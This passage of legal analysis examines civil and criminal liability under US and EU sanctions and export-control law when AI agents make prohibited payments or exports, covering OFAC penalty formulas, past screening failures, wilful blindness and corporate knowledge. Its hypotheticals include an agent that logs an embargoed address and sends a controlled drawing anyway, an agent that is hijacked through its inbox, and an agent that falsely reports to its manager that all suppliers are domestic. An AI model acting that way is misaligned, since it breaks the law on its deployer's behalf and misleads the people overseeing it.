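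The base in other cases is far lower. If the violator disclosed the violation, it is half the value of the transaction, up to $188,850 per violation. If not, OFAC uses a schedule that sets the base at $1,000 for a transaction below $1,000 and $10,000 for one between $1,000 and $10,000, then rises in steps to the maximum for transactions of $200,000 or more. *Did OFAC Just Change How Sanctions Penalties Work* (2026), which the AI model Claude wrote for the Mr. Sanctions blog, points out that disclosure can therefore save much more than half. For a $500 payment, the base falls from $1,000 to $250.

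The retailer's agent made 400 payments of $500. The table compares that pattern with two other ways of paying the same $200,000.

| Base penalty | 1 payment of $200,000 | 400 payments of $500 | 20,000 payments of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, disclosed | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Not egregious, undisclosed | $377,700 | $400,000 | $20 million |
| Egregious, disclosed | $200,000 | $75.5 million | $3.8 billion |
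| Egregious, undisclosed | $400,000 | $151.1 million | $7.6 billion |

These are starting points, and OFAC would not collect billions from a small retailer. If the blocked person were on the list of foreign drug traffickers, a separate statute would raise the cap to $1,876,699 per violation.

The retailer's case would probably not count as egregious. Nobody there knew about the wallet, the sums were small, and OFAC had listed the address only a month before the first payment. But the retailer had no screening and didn't notice the problem for ten weeks. The argument for recklessness would be stronger if the agent's logs showed that it had found the address on OFAC's list and paid anyway.

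In the last step, OFAC generally takes up to 25% off for a first violation. A violator that did not disclose but cooperated substantially can get a further 25% to 40% off. If OFAC added these reductions together, the $400,000 figure for an undisclosed violation would fall to between $140,000 and $200,000. Poor compliance, concealment or management involvement would raise the penalty.

A case against the freight forwarder Fracht shows how weak controls can lead to the higher scale. Fracht paid $885,000 to charter an aircraft that OFAC had blocked, and later paid a $110,000 late fee. According to JD Supra's *OFAC Enforcement Spotlight* (2025), OFAC blamed the company's lack of controls to detect the warning signs. OFAC set a base penalty of $2,147,700, the statutory maximum for the two payments, so it seems to have treated the case as egregious. It then reduced the penalty by 25% for cooperation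 and remedial work.

A company that disputes a proposed penalty has 30 days to respond to OFAC and can later sue in federal court, but few do. Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* counts 11 settlements among OFAC's 14 actions that year, which helps explain why courts have said so little about strict liability for software.

### Commerce's method and the rise in penalties

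The Commerce Department also considers whether a case is egregious and whether the violator disclosed it, but its officials have more room to choose the starting penalty. The maximum penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction. The department's 2024 penalty rule, which Public Now reposted, calls for significantly higher penalties for egregious violations that affect national security, and for resolving minor ones quickly with a low penalty or none. It also treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor.

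The method is hard to apply to the drawing because the Ohio firm's agent gave the file away to get a quote, so there was no sale price. Officials would probably have to estimate what the technology was worth. The maximum for a single email would be $374,474, or twice the technology's value if that is greater. If Commerce rejected the camera maker's argument that it had published its code, and treated each of the 11 foreign downloads as an export, the maximum in that case would be about $4.1 million. The maximum for each ITAR violation is higher, at about $1.27 million or twice the value of the transaction.

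Commerce's civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in calendar year 2025, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. In February 2026 BIS (2026) announced a settlement of about $252 million with Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment, for 56 alleged violations over exports to China. The penalty was the second-highest in the Bureau's history and, the law firm ArentFox Schiff notes, the statutory maximum of twice the value of the transactions. CSIS found that export control fines had reached three times their recent average by October, according to a summary by Newsroom America. CSIS adds that legislation before Congress could raise them again.

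These totals reflect the government's priorities more than the risk from an agent's mistake, because a few large cases about chip technology and China account for most of the money. OFAC's total is similarly concentrated. It rose from about $49 million in 2024 to more than $265 million in 2025, but about $216 million of the 2025 total came from one venture capital firm, GVA Capital, which had managed investments for a sanctioned Russian billionaire.

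### Cases where automated systems failed

OFAC has dealt with errors by ordinary software for years. The companies below all had some automated control that let prohibited transactions through.

| Company | What failed | Violations | Paid to OFAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple (2019) | Name matching | 47 | $466,912 |
| Amazon (2020) | Screening of addresses and names | Not published | $134,523 |
| SAP (2021) | No blocking by location | 190 | $2,132,174 |
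| Microsoft (2023) | Screening of resellers' customers | 1,339 | $2,980,266 |
| Interactive Brokers (2025) | Controls on customers' locations and on restricted trades | Over 12,000 | About $11.8 million |
| Bank of America (2026) | Payment routing, alert handling and list updates | 475 | $11,662,930 |

Apple's screening tool missed a Slovenian app developer on OFAC's sanctions list because OFAC had listed the company as "SIS d.o.o." and Apple's records had "SIS DOO". Apple also missed the developer's owner, whom OFAC had listed by name, because it screened only the people it recorded as developers and he was recorded as an account administrator. Apple went on paying for the company's apps for more than four years. Because Apple disclosed the violations, the base penalty was half of the roughly $1.15 million involved, and OFAC then reduced it by about a fifth.

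Amazon's filters missed orders to "Yalta, Krimea" because of the spelling, and they missed orders addressed to Iranian embassies. In several hundred instances they missed correctly spelled names from OFAC's list. The maximum penalty was more than $1 billion, which implies thousands of violations. But the goods were worth only about $269,000 and Amazon had disclosed the sales, so it paid half the value of the goods.

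Microsoft sold software through resellers and often didn't know who the final customers were. Its screening did not combine information from its different databases, and missed some names written in Cyrillic or Chinese characters. It could also miss companies that were blocked only because of who owned them. A few employees in Russia also seem to have deliberately evaded the controls.

SAP was even more at fault. Users in Iran downloaded its software and updates because neither SAP nor its delivery contractor blocked them by location. Internal audits had recommended such blocking since 2006, but SAP didn't introduce it until 2015. Some of its sales partners also sold to Iranian customers. SAP also reached agreements with the Justice and Commerce Departments, and paid more than $8 million in total.

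The two recent cases suggest that penalties for this kind of failure are growing, though both cases involved financial firms with far more transactions at risk. Interactive Brokers, an electronic brokerage, served customers in Iran, Cuba, Syria and Crimea whom its controls should have blocked. At Bank of America, a design flaw in a customer screening system gave low or medium priority to alerts in which a person's name and date of birth both matched OFAC's list exactly. Mr. Sanctions reports that three listed people made 31 transactions before the bank fixed the flaw.

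OFAC treated the Bank of America case as non-egregious even though the bank had known since March 2022 that there were blocked banks in its routing directory. The bank had reported only 62 of the 475 violations voluntarily, and OFAC gave it no reduction from the base penalty. It paid about 79% of the value of the transactions, where Microsoft had paid about a quarter. (The same month, the Treasury's financial crimes unit imposed a separate $1.2 billion penalty on the bank over broader compliance failures, according to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*.)

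ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025) reports a related case against ShapeShift, a defunct cryptocurrency exchange that processed transactions for users in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria. ShapeShift had not disclosed the transactions, and paid $750,000.

OFAC did not accept software error as an excuse in any of these cases. But it used its discretion heavily, and the companies that came forward paid a small fraction of the maximum penalty. These outcomes are probably the best available guide to how it would treat a first honest mistake by an AI agent. Agents may fail differently, though. A current language model would easily recognise "Krimea" as Crimea, but it might dismiss an alert as unimportant because the invoice was overdue.

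### Arguments for strict liability when the actor is a machine

The main argument for strict liability is that it puts the penalty on whoever can prevent the transfer. The retailer chose to give its agent a wallet and could have checked every address against OFAC's list with a few lines of ordinary code. OFAC can't inspect every company's agents in advance, but a retailer that expects to pay for violations however they happen has a reason to look for the cheapest way to avoid them, which may be one no regulator has thought of.

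Strict liability also affects how much a company uses an agent. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Steven Shavell showed that a careful actor under a negligence rule has no reason to consider the remaining harm, so it does too much of the risky activity. An agent that handles 99.99% of payments correctly still makes about 100 mistakes in a million. Under a negligence rule, a deployer that has taken due care could ignore those mistakes when deciding whether to automate one million payments or ten million.

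The difficulty of proving fault is a stronger argument for strict liability when an agent makes the transfer than when an employee does. A regulator can ask a clerk why they sent a payment, but an agent's explanations are unreliable and its records may be split between several companies. If OFAC had to prove that a person was careless, a company with poor logs would be in a better position than one with good logs. Strict liability removes that advantage when OFAC decides whether the company is liable.

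Strict liability doesn't entirely remove the question of fault. The retailer's base penalty could be $400,000 or $151 million, depending on recklessness and awareness, so OFAC still has to answer the difficult questions about state of mind when it calculates the amount. A large company that has plainly broken the rules may save far more money by contesting fault than by contesting liability.

### Objections and replies

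A clerk who misreads a list might send three bad payments before someone notices, while an agent can send thousands overnight. As the table above shows, the number of payments matters little if the retailer discloses the violations and the case is not egregious, because the base penalty then depends on the payments' value. Amazon's settlement is an example.

The objection is stronger when the deployer doesn't disclose. Some agents now pay a few cents at a time for data or web pages. Suppose an agent buys $1,000 worth of data from a blocked supplier in 100,000 payments of one cent. The base penalty is $500 if the deployer discloses and $100 million if it doesn't. OFAC can depart from its formula and surely would here, but the deployer would be relying on OFAC's discretion. OFAC wrote the schedule for payments that people or banks make one by one. It could fix the problem fairly easily by treating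 a run of tiny automated payments to one recipient as a single transaction under the schedule.

The objection that the deployer may have had no precaution available is weak in the payments case, because checking an address is easy. It is somewhat stronger for the drawing, because classifying a file is much harder than checking an address. Even there, the firm could have kept controlled drawings out of the agent's reach or required approval for emails to foreign recipients.

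The objection is strongest when an attacker hijacks an agent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that it may never be possible to stop such attacks completely. A deployer could do everything experts recommend and still break the law. The reply is that the deployer can still decide which permissions the agent has. A company that gives an agent both an open inbox and a funded wallet has accepted a risk it could have avoided. I find this persuasive for large companies that chose the arrangement knowingly, and less so for a small shop that bought a product with those settings already switched on.

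Strict liability is also harder to defend when companies cannot get an answer about what the rules require. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that Commerce is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) likewise reports less public engagement and slower licensing.

**Firms may stop using agents.** Strict liability could lead companies to give up useful agents, much as banks have sometimes refused whole categories of customers because of sanctions risk. But strict liability already applies to payments made by human employees, so a company has a reason to switch to an agent if it makes fewer prohibited payments than the staff it replaces. Because an agent's errors come in clusters, a company might still prefer a low, steady rate of human mistakes to a small chance of a very large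 penalty. Insurance would normally help with that kind of risk, but insurers often exclude fines, and some places do not allow them to cover fines.

Law professor Jennifer Arlen argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that making companies strictly liable for their employees' crimes can discourage them from monitoring, because monitoring produces evidence against the company. Strict liability for AI agents' transfers could likewise discourage companies from keeping or reviewing the agents' logs.

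OFAC tries to solve this with a discount. When it adopted its guidelines in 2009, it said that disclosure would cut the base penalty by at least half, to encourage people to come forward. Whether this works depends on what the retailer already knows. If it has found the 400 payments, disclosure costs about $100,000. Staying silent would cost $400,000 if OFAC found out and still treated the case as non-egregious, so silence would be cheaper on average if the chance of discovery was below one in four. But hiding known violations would probably make the case egregious, which would raise the penalty to $151 million. Silence would then be cheaper only if the chance of discovery was below about one in 1,500.

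A retailer that has never reviewed its payments has hidden nothing, so it faces the one-in-four gamble and saves the cost of a review. OFAC does count a weak compliance programme against a violator, and Bank of America lost any penalty reduction after running only one narrow review of its past payments. That may not be enough to make a small company check. OFAC could strengthen the incentive by saying in advance that letting an agent spend money without ever reviewing its payments is reckless.

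A reasonable-care defence, like the one in the EU's Russia rules, would help a deployer whose well-protected agent was hijacked or whose vendor had supplied an outdated list. It would not help the retailer, which never checked a public list, and it probably would not help the Ohio firm, whose agent had opened a file with an export-control notice on it. It would also burden investigators, who would have to examine a company's precautions before they could establish a violation. OFAC already considers those precautions when it sets the penalty amount, so it would probably be better to make that stage more predictable, starting with the treatment of very small payments.

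## Knowledge and intent in criminal cases

A criminal conviction, unlike a civil penalty, depends on what some person knew and intended. When an AI agent makes the transfer, the agent's log may be the only record of the relevant facts.

### Wilfulness

Criminal penalties require a willful violation, but neither the *Penalties* section on export controls nor the emergency powers statute in the U.S. Code defines "willfully". Courts generally follow *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun sales. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the particular licensing rule. A finance director who pays a supplier she knows is in Iran, and knows that this is illegal, acts willfully even if she has never heard of OFAC. She does not act willfully if she sincerely believes the law allows small payments.

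Under this definition, none of the three example cases is a crime. The procurement manager didn't know about the email, the finance director didn't know who owned the wallet, and the engineer was at home when the agent published the code.

Prosecutors rarely have a confession, so they usually prove wilfulness from circumstances, such as false shipping labels or a request to keep the buyer's name out of the paperwork. Some of this evidence is never created when an agent does the work, because nobody has to brief a colleague. But people usually instruct agents in writing, and a prompt asking for a way to pay Iran that the bank won't notice would be strong evidence of intent. Juries can still fail to agree on such charges, as one did in 2025 on the sanctions count against Roman Storm, a developer of the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash.

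Besides fines and prison, a convicted exporter forfeits the exported technology and any property used in the offence. The Commerce Department can also ban the offender from exporting for up to ten years and extend the ban to related people, such as those in positions of responsibility.

### Knowledge under the EAR

BIS defines knowledge to include both actual knowledge that something is true and "awareness of a high probability" that it is. It infers this awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts they knew or wilfully avoided learning them. A person can meet this definition without knowing that the conduct is illegal.

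The definition of knowledge matters mainly for the civil violations that strict liability doesn't cover. An ordinary pump may need no licence for most buyers, but BIS forbids exporters to "knowingly" send it to a prohibited user or for a prohibited use. If an agent sells the pump to a missile programme, the seller has broken this rule only if it knew who the buyer was. BIS advises companies to look for "red flags", abnormal circumstances that suggest an inappropriate buyer, use or destination. An agent that handles orders from start to finish may receive red flags that no employee sees.

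BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed a broader test, based on what a reasonable person would have thought "more likely than not". BIS also proposed deleting the words "known to the person" from the passage about disregarded facts. The current definition keeps the old wording. If BIS had adopted the proposal, it could have argued that a company "knew" whatever a reasonable company would have found in its agent's log.

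BIS now relies more on its existing definition of knowledge. NYU Compliance & Enforcement's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a $140 million resolution in July 2025 with a maker of chip design software over exports to China. The BIS part of the case depended on what the company had reason to know as well as what it actually knew. The company also pleaded guilty in the criminal part, so the same exports can lead to liability under both standards.

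### Wilful blindness

Courts don't let defendants avoid a knowledge requirement by deliberately avoiding the facts. The U.S. Supreme Court (2011) set out the modern test in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a patent case. Pentalpha copied SEB's deep fryer from a model sold overseas, which Pentalpha's chief executive knew was unlikely to carry US patent markings. The company then asked a lawyer whether it could lawfully sell its fryer, without telling him that the fryer was a copy. The Court held that a jury could find Pentalpha wilfully blind to SEB's patent.

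To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate action to avoid learning it. Someone who merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk is reckless, and someone who should have known of the risk but didn't is negligent. The Court rejected a looser test, "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, partly because it required no active effort to stay ignorant.

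The Court also cited *Spurr v. United States* (1899), which concerned a statute against "willfully" certifying cheques that the customer's account couldn't cover. A bank officer violated it if he "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" of whether the money was there. The export and sanctions statutes also use "willfully", so *Spurr* is useful authority against a deployer who deliberately avoids learning whom its agent pays.

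Justice Kennedy dissented in *Global-Tech*, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges shouldn't extend a statute by analogy. He pointed out that a person can think something is probably true and still conclude that it isn't. His objection is unlikely to help a defendant, though, because nearly every federal appeals court accepts the wilful blindness doctrine.

The EAR definition of knowledge is easier to satisfy than wilful blindness, because awareness of a high probability is enough and deliberate avoidance is only one way to prove it. Wilful blindness mainly substitutes for knowledge of the facts, so prosecutors must still show that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. A deliberate effort not to learn where a payment is going often suggests that they did.

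### Serious negligence in the EU

Directive 2024/1226 requires EU member states to criminalise intentional breaches of EU sanctions. For trade in military items and listed dual-use items, they must also criminalise breaches committed through serious negligence. If a Munich firm's agent emailed a controlled drawing to Russia after the firm's managers had ignored repeated warnings that it was attaching such files to emails, a prosecutor might be able to convict a manager without proving that anyone knew about the Russian recipient.

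The EU is therefore more lenient than the US on civil penalties, where it mostly requires fault, but stricter on crimes of this kind. The directive covers only sanctions, so whether an unlicensed email to Shenzhen under the ordinary dual-use rules is a crime depends on national law. How careless someone must be for negligence to count as serious also depends on national law.

### How a company comes to know something

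A company has no mind, so courts look at the people who act for it. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that for two thousand years, from the Roman *universitas* to the modern corporation, nonhuman legal persons have had human officeholders whom the law can question and prosecute. AI agents, by contrast, can act without any legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human who bears responsibility.

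Imputation is the ordinary way to attribute knowledge to a company. Under section 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal has notice of a fact that its agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. The main exception is for an agent who acts against the principal's interests. If a human buyer at the Ohio firm had read the export-control notice and sent the drawing anyway, the firm would have notice of it too. It is less clear how far this rule applies under the EAR. Export Law Blog, discussing a case against Amplifier Research, pointed out that the regulations don't specify when a company knows something, or whether every employee's knowledge counts.

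The First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) went further than imputation. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, a customer made 31 large cash withdrawals, each time using several cheques that were each for less than $10,000. The bank didn't report the withdrawals, although banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. Some employees knew about the withdrawals, and others knew about the reporting rule. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". The appeals court upheld the conviction and accepted that a company can act wilfully through "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations.

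Gervais and Nay describe this pooling of knowledge as a legal fiction that courts use to hold powerful organisations accountable, but not all courts accept it. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected the collective knowledge doctrine in a case about false claims against the government. One objection is that the doctrine could make a company guilty of fraud when none of its employees had been dishonest. Prosecutors outside New England can't assume that a court will accept it.

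### Whether an agent's log is the company's knowledge

Suppose one of the six machine shops in the drawing case is in Tehran. The agent notes in its log that the address is in an embargoed country, then emails the drawing anyway. If a human buyer had done this, the buyer's knowledge of the destination would have counted as the firm's.

Under existing rules, an AI agent's unread log entry probably doesn't give the company knowledge of what the entry records. Section 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency imputes an agent's knowledge to the principal, but the Restatement doesn't treat software as an agent. The doctrine in *Bank of New England* adds up what employees know, and no employee knows what is in an unread log. The government's best argument is that imputation is partly meant to stop principals from isolating themselves from facts their agents learn, a purpose that applies just as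 well to software.

*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute in Singapore, is probably the closest decision on what a company knows through its software. A company's trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the court had to decide whether the company knew that the buyers had made a mistake. The majority looked to the programmer's state of mind, which suited a program that followed fixed rules. That approach would be little use in the Tehran case, because the people who built the Ohio firm's agent had never heard of the machine shop.

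If nobody reads the log, a criminal charge would probably fail, because no person knew about the email when the agent sent it. The prosecution's best alternative would be to show flagrant indifference, for example by proving that the agent had flagged embargoed addresses for months and the firm had assigned nobody to review the flags.

A civil charge that depends on knowledge is more plausible. BIS once decided that Unisol knew its camera sale was illegal because another company had notified it. GW Thompson Law objected that Unisol may never have read the notification, which the charging letter didn't address. BIS could treat an agent's unread log the same way. Its case would be stronger if an outsider had emailed a warning to the firm's mailbox and only the agent had opened it, because the warning would then have reached the company in the ordinary way.

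If an agent makes a restricted transfer by email to Tehran on Friday and an employee first learns of it from the log on Monday, the employee can't have acted wilfully on Friday, because the guilty state of mind has to exist at the time of the act. But from Monday the employee knows, and the firm probably knows through the employee. If the employee then lets the agent keep emailing Tehran, the later emails could be crimes, since the law also covers people who permit a violation.

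If a firm has switched off an agent's logging, the reason matters more than the missing log. A firm that did so to save storage costs, with no suspicion of a problem, may be careless but isn't wilfully blind. A manager who did so after hearing that the agent had been writing to Iranian suppliers has probably met both requirements for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech*. Failing to keep the records that the EAR require is itself a violation, and a crime if wilful. Deleting logs to frustrate an investigation is a separate and serious offence.

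Gervais and Nay would also apply wilful blindness to testing. They argue that stress tests for agents are practical, so courts may infer knowledge when a deployer declines to investigate how an opaque system behaves. This seems to go beyond *Global-Tech* in most cases. A deployer can know that agents can be unpredictable without believing that this agent is probably sending emails to Iran, and failing to run a test is usually an omission rather than a deliberate step to avoid learning a particular fact.

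Suppose the agent wrongly reports in its daily summary to the manager that all six shops are in the United States. If the manager believes it, they have neither knowledge nor wilful blindness. The defence is weaker if the manager knows that earlier summaries were wrong.

A false summary can cause a different violation. If the firm repeats the claim to BIS, for example in a licence application, then according to BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* it must correct the statement when it receives information that would lead a "reasonably prudent person" to know that a material fact had changed. This duty depends on what the firm has received, not only on what someone there realised, so an accurate entry in an unread log could trigger it.

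### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin propose that the law not depend on an AI system's state of mind. They argue that tests of what a defendant knew or intended exist mainly to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a person accused of making online threats had some understanding that the messages were threatening, because people might otherwise censor their own lawful speech. Software has no liberty to protect, and fear of punishment doesn't deter it from speaking.

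One proposal is for the law to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where a rule requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, the people who design, maintain and use the AI would instead have to act reasonably. Under this proposal, nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a person with a program.

In the Tehran case, a court would presume that the agent intended to send the drawing to Iran and would ask whether the firm had taken reasonable care. The firm probably hadn't, since it gave the agent both the design folder and an unrestricted mailbox.

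The proposal can't do the same for crimes that require willfulness. The person who would go to prison is human, so the liberty that Ayres and Balkin say subjective tests protect is at stake again. They mention criminal law among the areas that depend on intent, but their worked examples are defamation and copyright. A court can't remove the word "willfully" from a statute, although Congress could.

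For most civil violations, the proposal would be more lenient than current law, which holds a deployer liable even if it took reasonable care. The proposal would expand liability most where civil rules require knowledge, as with the sale of a pump to a missile programme. In those cases it would have much the same effect as the reasonable-person test that BIS proposed in 2004, but only for companies that use AI.

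Congress could also create a separate offence for companies, which can't go to prison. Ayres and Balkin cite a 2023 Senate bill on AI in finance that would have removed the state-of-mind requirement for certain securities violations unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that California and New York statutes on advanced AI refer to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if committed by a human". Those statutes use the phrase only to describe risks, but legislators could use similar wording to penalise a company whose agent makes a transfer that would be wilful if an employee had made it.

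Gervais and Nay suggest endangerment offences, which punish people for creating an unjustifiable risk even if no harm follows. This would shift the focus from the email to the decision to deploy the agent, for which a human could be blamed. They warn that a broad version could discourage useful innovation.

### What changes when the company finds out

A company that learns of an unlawful export may not keep dealing with the exported item as before. General Prohibition Ten of the EAR forbids anyone to sell, transfer, finance, use, store, forward or otherwise service an item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. No licence exception applies to this prohibition.

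Suppose the Shenzhen shop replies to the Ohio firm with a quote and a question about the drawing. A manager who now understands what happened can't simply answer, because that would probably mean servicing or transferring the same technology again. Ordering the part is also risky, because the BIS enforcement rules cover negotiations that facilitate such dealings. Unlike the original email, either act would involve a person who knew the facts, and it could be a crime if the manager also knew it was illegal.

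The prohibition also applies to outsiders who know about the violation. International Trade Insights reports that BIS published a list of aircraft linked to violations involving Russia and Belarus "to put the world on notice". A cloud provider that learns it is storing an unlawfully exported file is in a similar position to a mechanic who services one of those planes.

A company that discloses a violation can ask BIS for permission to continue dealings that the prohibition would otherwise block. Bringing an exported item back to the United States requires only a notification. This return rule suits a machine better than an emailed drawing, which the recipient can't really return. Asking the Shenzhen shop to delete its copy is sensible, but "dispose of" is one of the prohibited acts, so a careful firm would tell BIS about the request.

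The EAR generally don't require the firm to report its own violation. If the drawing had been ITAR technical data, the firm would have had to tell the State Department immediately, because ITAR requires this for exports to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. In the payments case, the retailer can't pay the supplier's last invoice, even though the work is finished. It has to freeze the money it owes and report it to OFAC.

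### Using an agent to stay ignorant

Using an agent to avoid learning a fact doesn't protect anyone from criminal liability. Suppose the finance director suspects that a cheap photo editor is in Iran and tells the agent to pay the invoices without showing her any supplier details. She believes the editor is probably in Iran and has taken a deliberate step to avoid confirming it. In a similar example, Enzer and colleagues warn that a deployer could face criminal charges if it knows that its agent deals with poorly vetted counterparties and deliberately avoids sanctions screening.

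Federal law punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves, even if the intermediary is not guilty of anything. A person who wilfully has an AI agent make an illegal transfer can therefore be guilty even though the software has no guilty mind.

A finance director who never considered where the supplier was might cost the retailer a large civil penalty, but she hasn't committed a crime. Because *Global-Tech* requires an actual belief about a particular fact, some people may escape criminal liability by avoiding thinking about the subject at all.

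The hardest case is a deployer who knows that an agent will make some prohibited payments, but not which ones. If a company expects 100 errors in a million payments, it can be almost certain that at least one will happen, and the EAR definition of knowledge includes things that are "substantially certain to occur". Courts would probably resist this literal reading in a criminal case. A builder who knows that large projects tend to cause injuries doesn't knowingly injure a particular worker. But if the finance director learns that the errors concern one supplier, her belief is about particular payments, and a jury could find that she acted wilfully if she leaves the agent running.

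## What the deployer must do

US law requires fairly little of a deployer in advance. A company can generally give an agent a mailbox or a wallet without asking any government agency, and OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) describes the agency's basic requirement simply as not violating its sanctions programmes. Much of what lawyers call compliance is voluntary, though it makes a violation less likely and can lower the penalty if one happens. But a few duties are compulsory, and an agent can breach some of them without sending anything.

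### What US law requires and what it only rewards

| Measure | Does US law require it? |
|---|---|
| Keeping records of transactions that sanctions rules cover | Yes, for 10 years |
| Keeping records of exports under the EAR | Yes, for five years |
| Freezing a blocked person's property | Yes |
| Reporting frozen property and rejected transactions to OFAC | Yes, within 10 business days |
| Asking questions when an export looks suspicious | In effect, yes |
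| Screening names, addresses and wallets | No |
| A written compliance programme, with audits and training | Generally no |
| Human approval of an agent's acts | No |
| Disclosing one's own violation | Generally no |

Under BIS's *§ 762.6 Period of retention*, a company must keep export records for five years from the latest of several events, including any later re-export it knows about. If the Ohio firm learns in the fourth year that the Shenzhen shop has passed the drawing to a customer in Vietnam, the five years start again. BIS's list of required records ends with a general category for other records a party makes or obtains about a transaction, which probably includes an agent's log of which shops it chose and what it attached. If the agent's vendor deletes logs after 30 days, the firm may break the rule without noticing, so it should keep its own copy.

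An agent trying to comply can also break the freezing rules by returning a blocked person's money. Suppose the blocked photo editor sends the online retailer a $500 refund by bank transfer, and the agent recognises the sender and returns the money. The refund is blocked property, so returning it is another prohibited dealing. The retailer should have put the money in a separate, interest-bearing account in the United States and reported it to OFAC. If the money had instead come from North Korea and no blocked person had an interest in it, the retailer should have rejected it. An instruction to refuse all payments from sanctioned parties would therefore lead the agent to mishandle the photo editor's refund.

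### OFAC's compliance framework

In *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments* (2019), OFAC names five components of a good compliance programme: management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. OFAC doesn't require a formal programme, but it has often treated the lack of one as an aggravating factor. An effective programme can reduce the penalty and help keep a case out of the egregious category. Banks' own regulators may expect more, so OFAC (2002) advises banks to check what those regulators require.

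The framework predates today's agents, but several parts apply to them easily. OFAC expects companies to calibrate compliance software to their own risks and test it routinely. It identifies common faults in screening software, such as outdated sanctions lists and a failure to recognise spellings like "Kuba" and "Soudan". A company that discovers a weakness should add a substitute control immediately, even before it finds the root cause. For the retailer, that could mean having a person review every payment while the vendor investigates.

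OFAC's 2021 guidance for the virtual currency industry is closer to the payments case. Cooley's *OFAC Issues Sanctions Compliance Guidance for Virtual Currency Industry* (2021) reports that OFAC wants programmes tailored to each company's risks and criticised new companies that launch without sanctions policies. OFAC has listed some blocked persons' wallet addresses since 2018. Ropes & Gray's *OFAC guidance for the virtual currency industry* says companies should load these into their monitoring software, watch for suspicious addresses that aren't listed, and consider reviewing past transactions. A retailer that pays suppliers in stablecoins isn't really part of the industry, but if it ignored the guidance, OFAC would probably ask why, since the advice was written for this kind of payment.

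### Commerce's red flags

The Commerce Department's main advice on customers, BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, contains "know your customer" guidance and 29 examples of red flags, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers or an order that lists a freight forwarder as the final destination. If the information that reaches a company contains no red flags, the company can usually rely on what the customer tells it and has no general duty to check. If there is a red flag, the company has to ask about the end use, end user or destination. If the answers don't explain the flag, it should drop the transaction or submit the facts to BIS. A company that goes ahead anyway risks being found to have had "knowledge" of a violation.

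This guidance protects an exporter whose customer lied. It would not have helped the Ohio firm, because the drawing needed a licence for China regardless of what the firm knew, and the shop was openly in Shenzhen.

BIS's warning against "self-blinding" matters more for agents. BIS tells companies not to cut off information that normally reaches them, and it usually treats a policy of avoiding bad news as an aggravating factor. Its example is a sales force that tells customers not to discuss what they will use the product for. A deployer could do much the same by accident if its sales agent collects customers' answers about end use but includes only prices and delivery dates in its daily summary, so that nobody at the company learns the answers. BIS adds that a firm may be blinding itself if it has no procedure for getting employees' knowledge to responsible senior officials. The same reasoning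 could easily be applied to an agent's warnings.

BIS also encourages exporters to check customers against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US government lists of restricted parties, and to research unfamiliar customers thoroughly, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export due diligence measures highlighted in BIS guidance*.

### The EU AI Act and responsibility for undesired acts

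Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets duties for deployers, the parties that use an AI system. As Reed and colleagues summarise them, a deployer must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, ensure the quality of the input data, monitor the system and keep logs, and suspend it if risks emerge. Most of these are duties of care, so a deployer must have a monitoring system but doesn't guarantee that it will prevent harm. The duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so an agent that collects quotes or pays invoices would normally fall outside them. The EU has postponed them until at least December 2027.

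A July 2026 study by Reed and colleagues also examines whether current regulation makes users of AI responsible for autonomous acts they neither wanted nor expected. It covers online platforms, data protection, UK financial services and the AI Act. Data protection law and UK financial regulation require particular outcomes, so in principle the reason for a failure does not matter. The Dutch tax authority, whose software marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected that argument. Platform rules, by contrast, require care and skill in managing risks, so a platform with good systems may comply even if its AI does something harmful.

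Reed and colleagues find that regulators soften the outcome-based rules in practice by publishing guidance and tending to be lenient with companies that follow it. No governance system can remove every risk, so it is hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure. The resulting standard, "due diligence", demands more than reasonable care but is well short of absolute.

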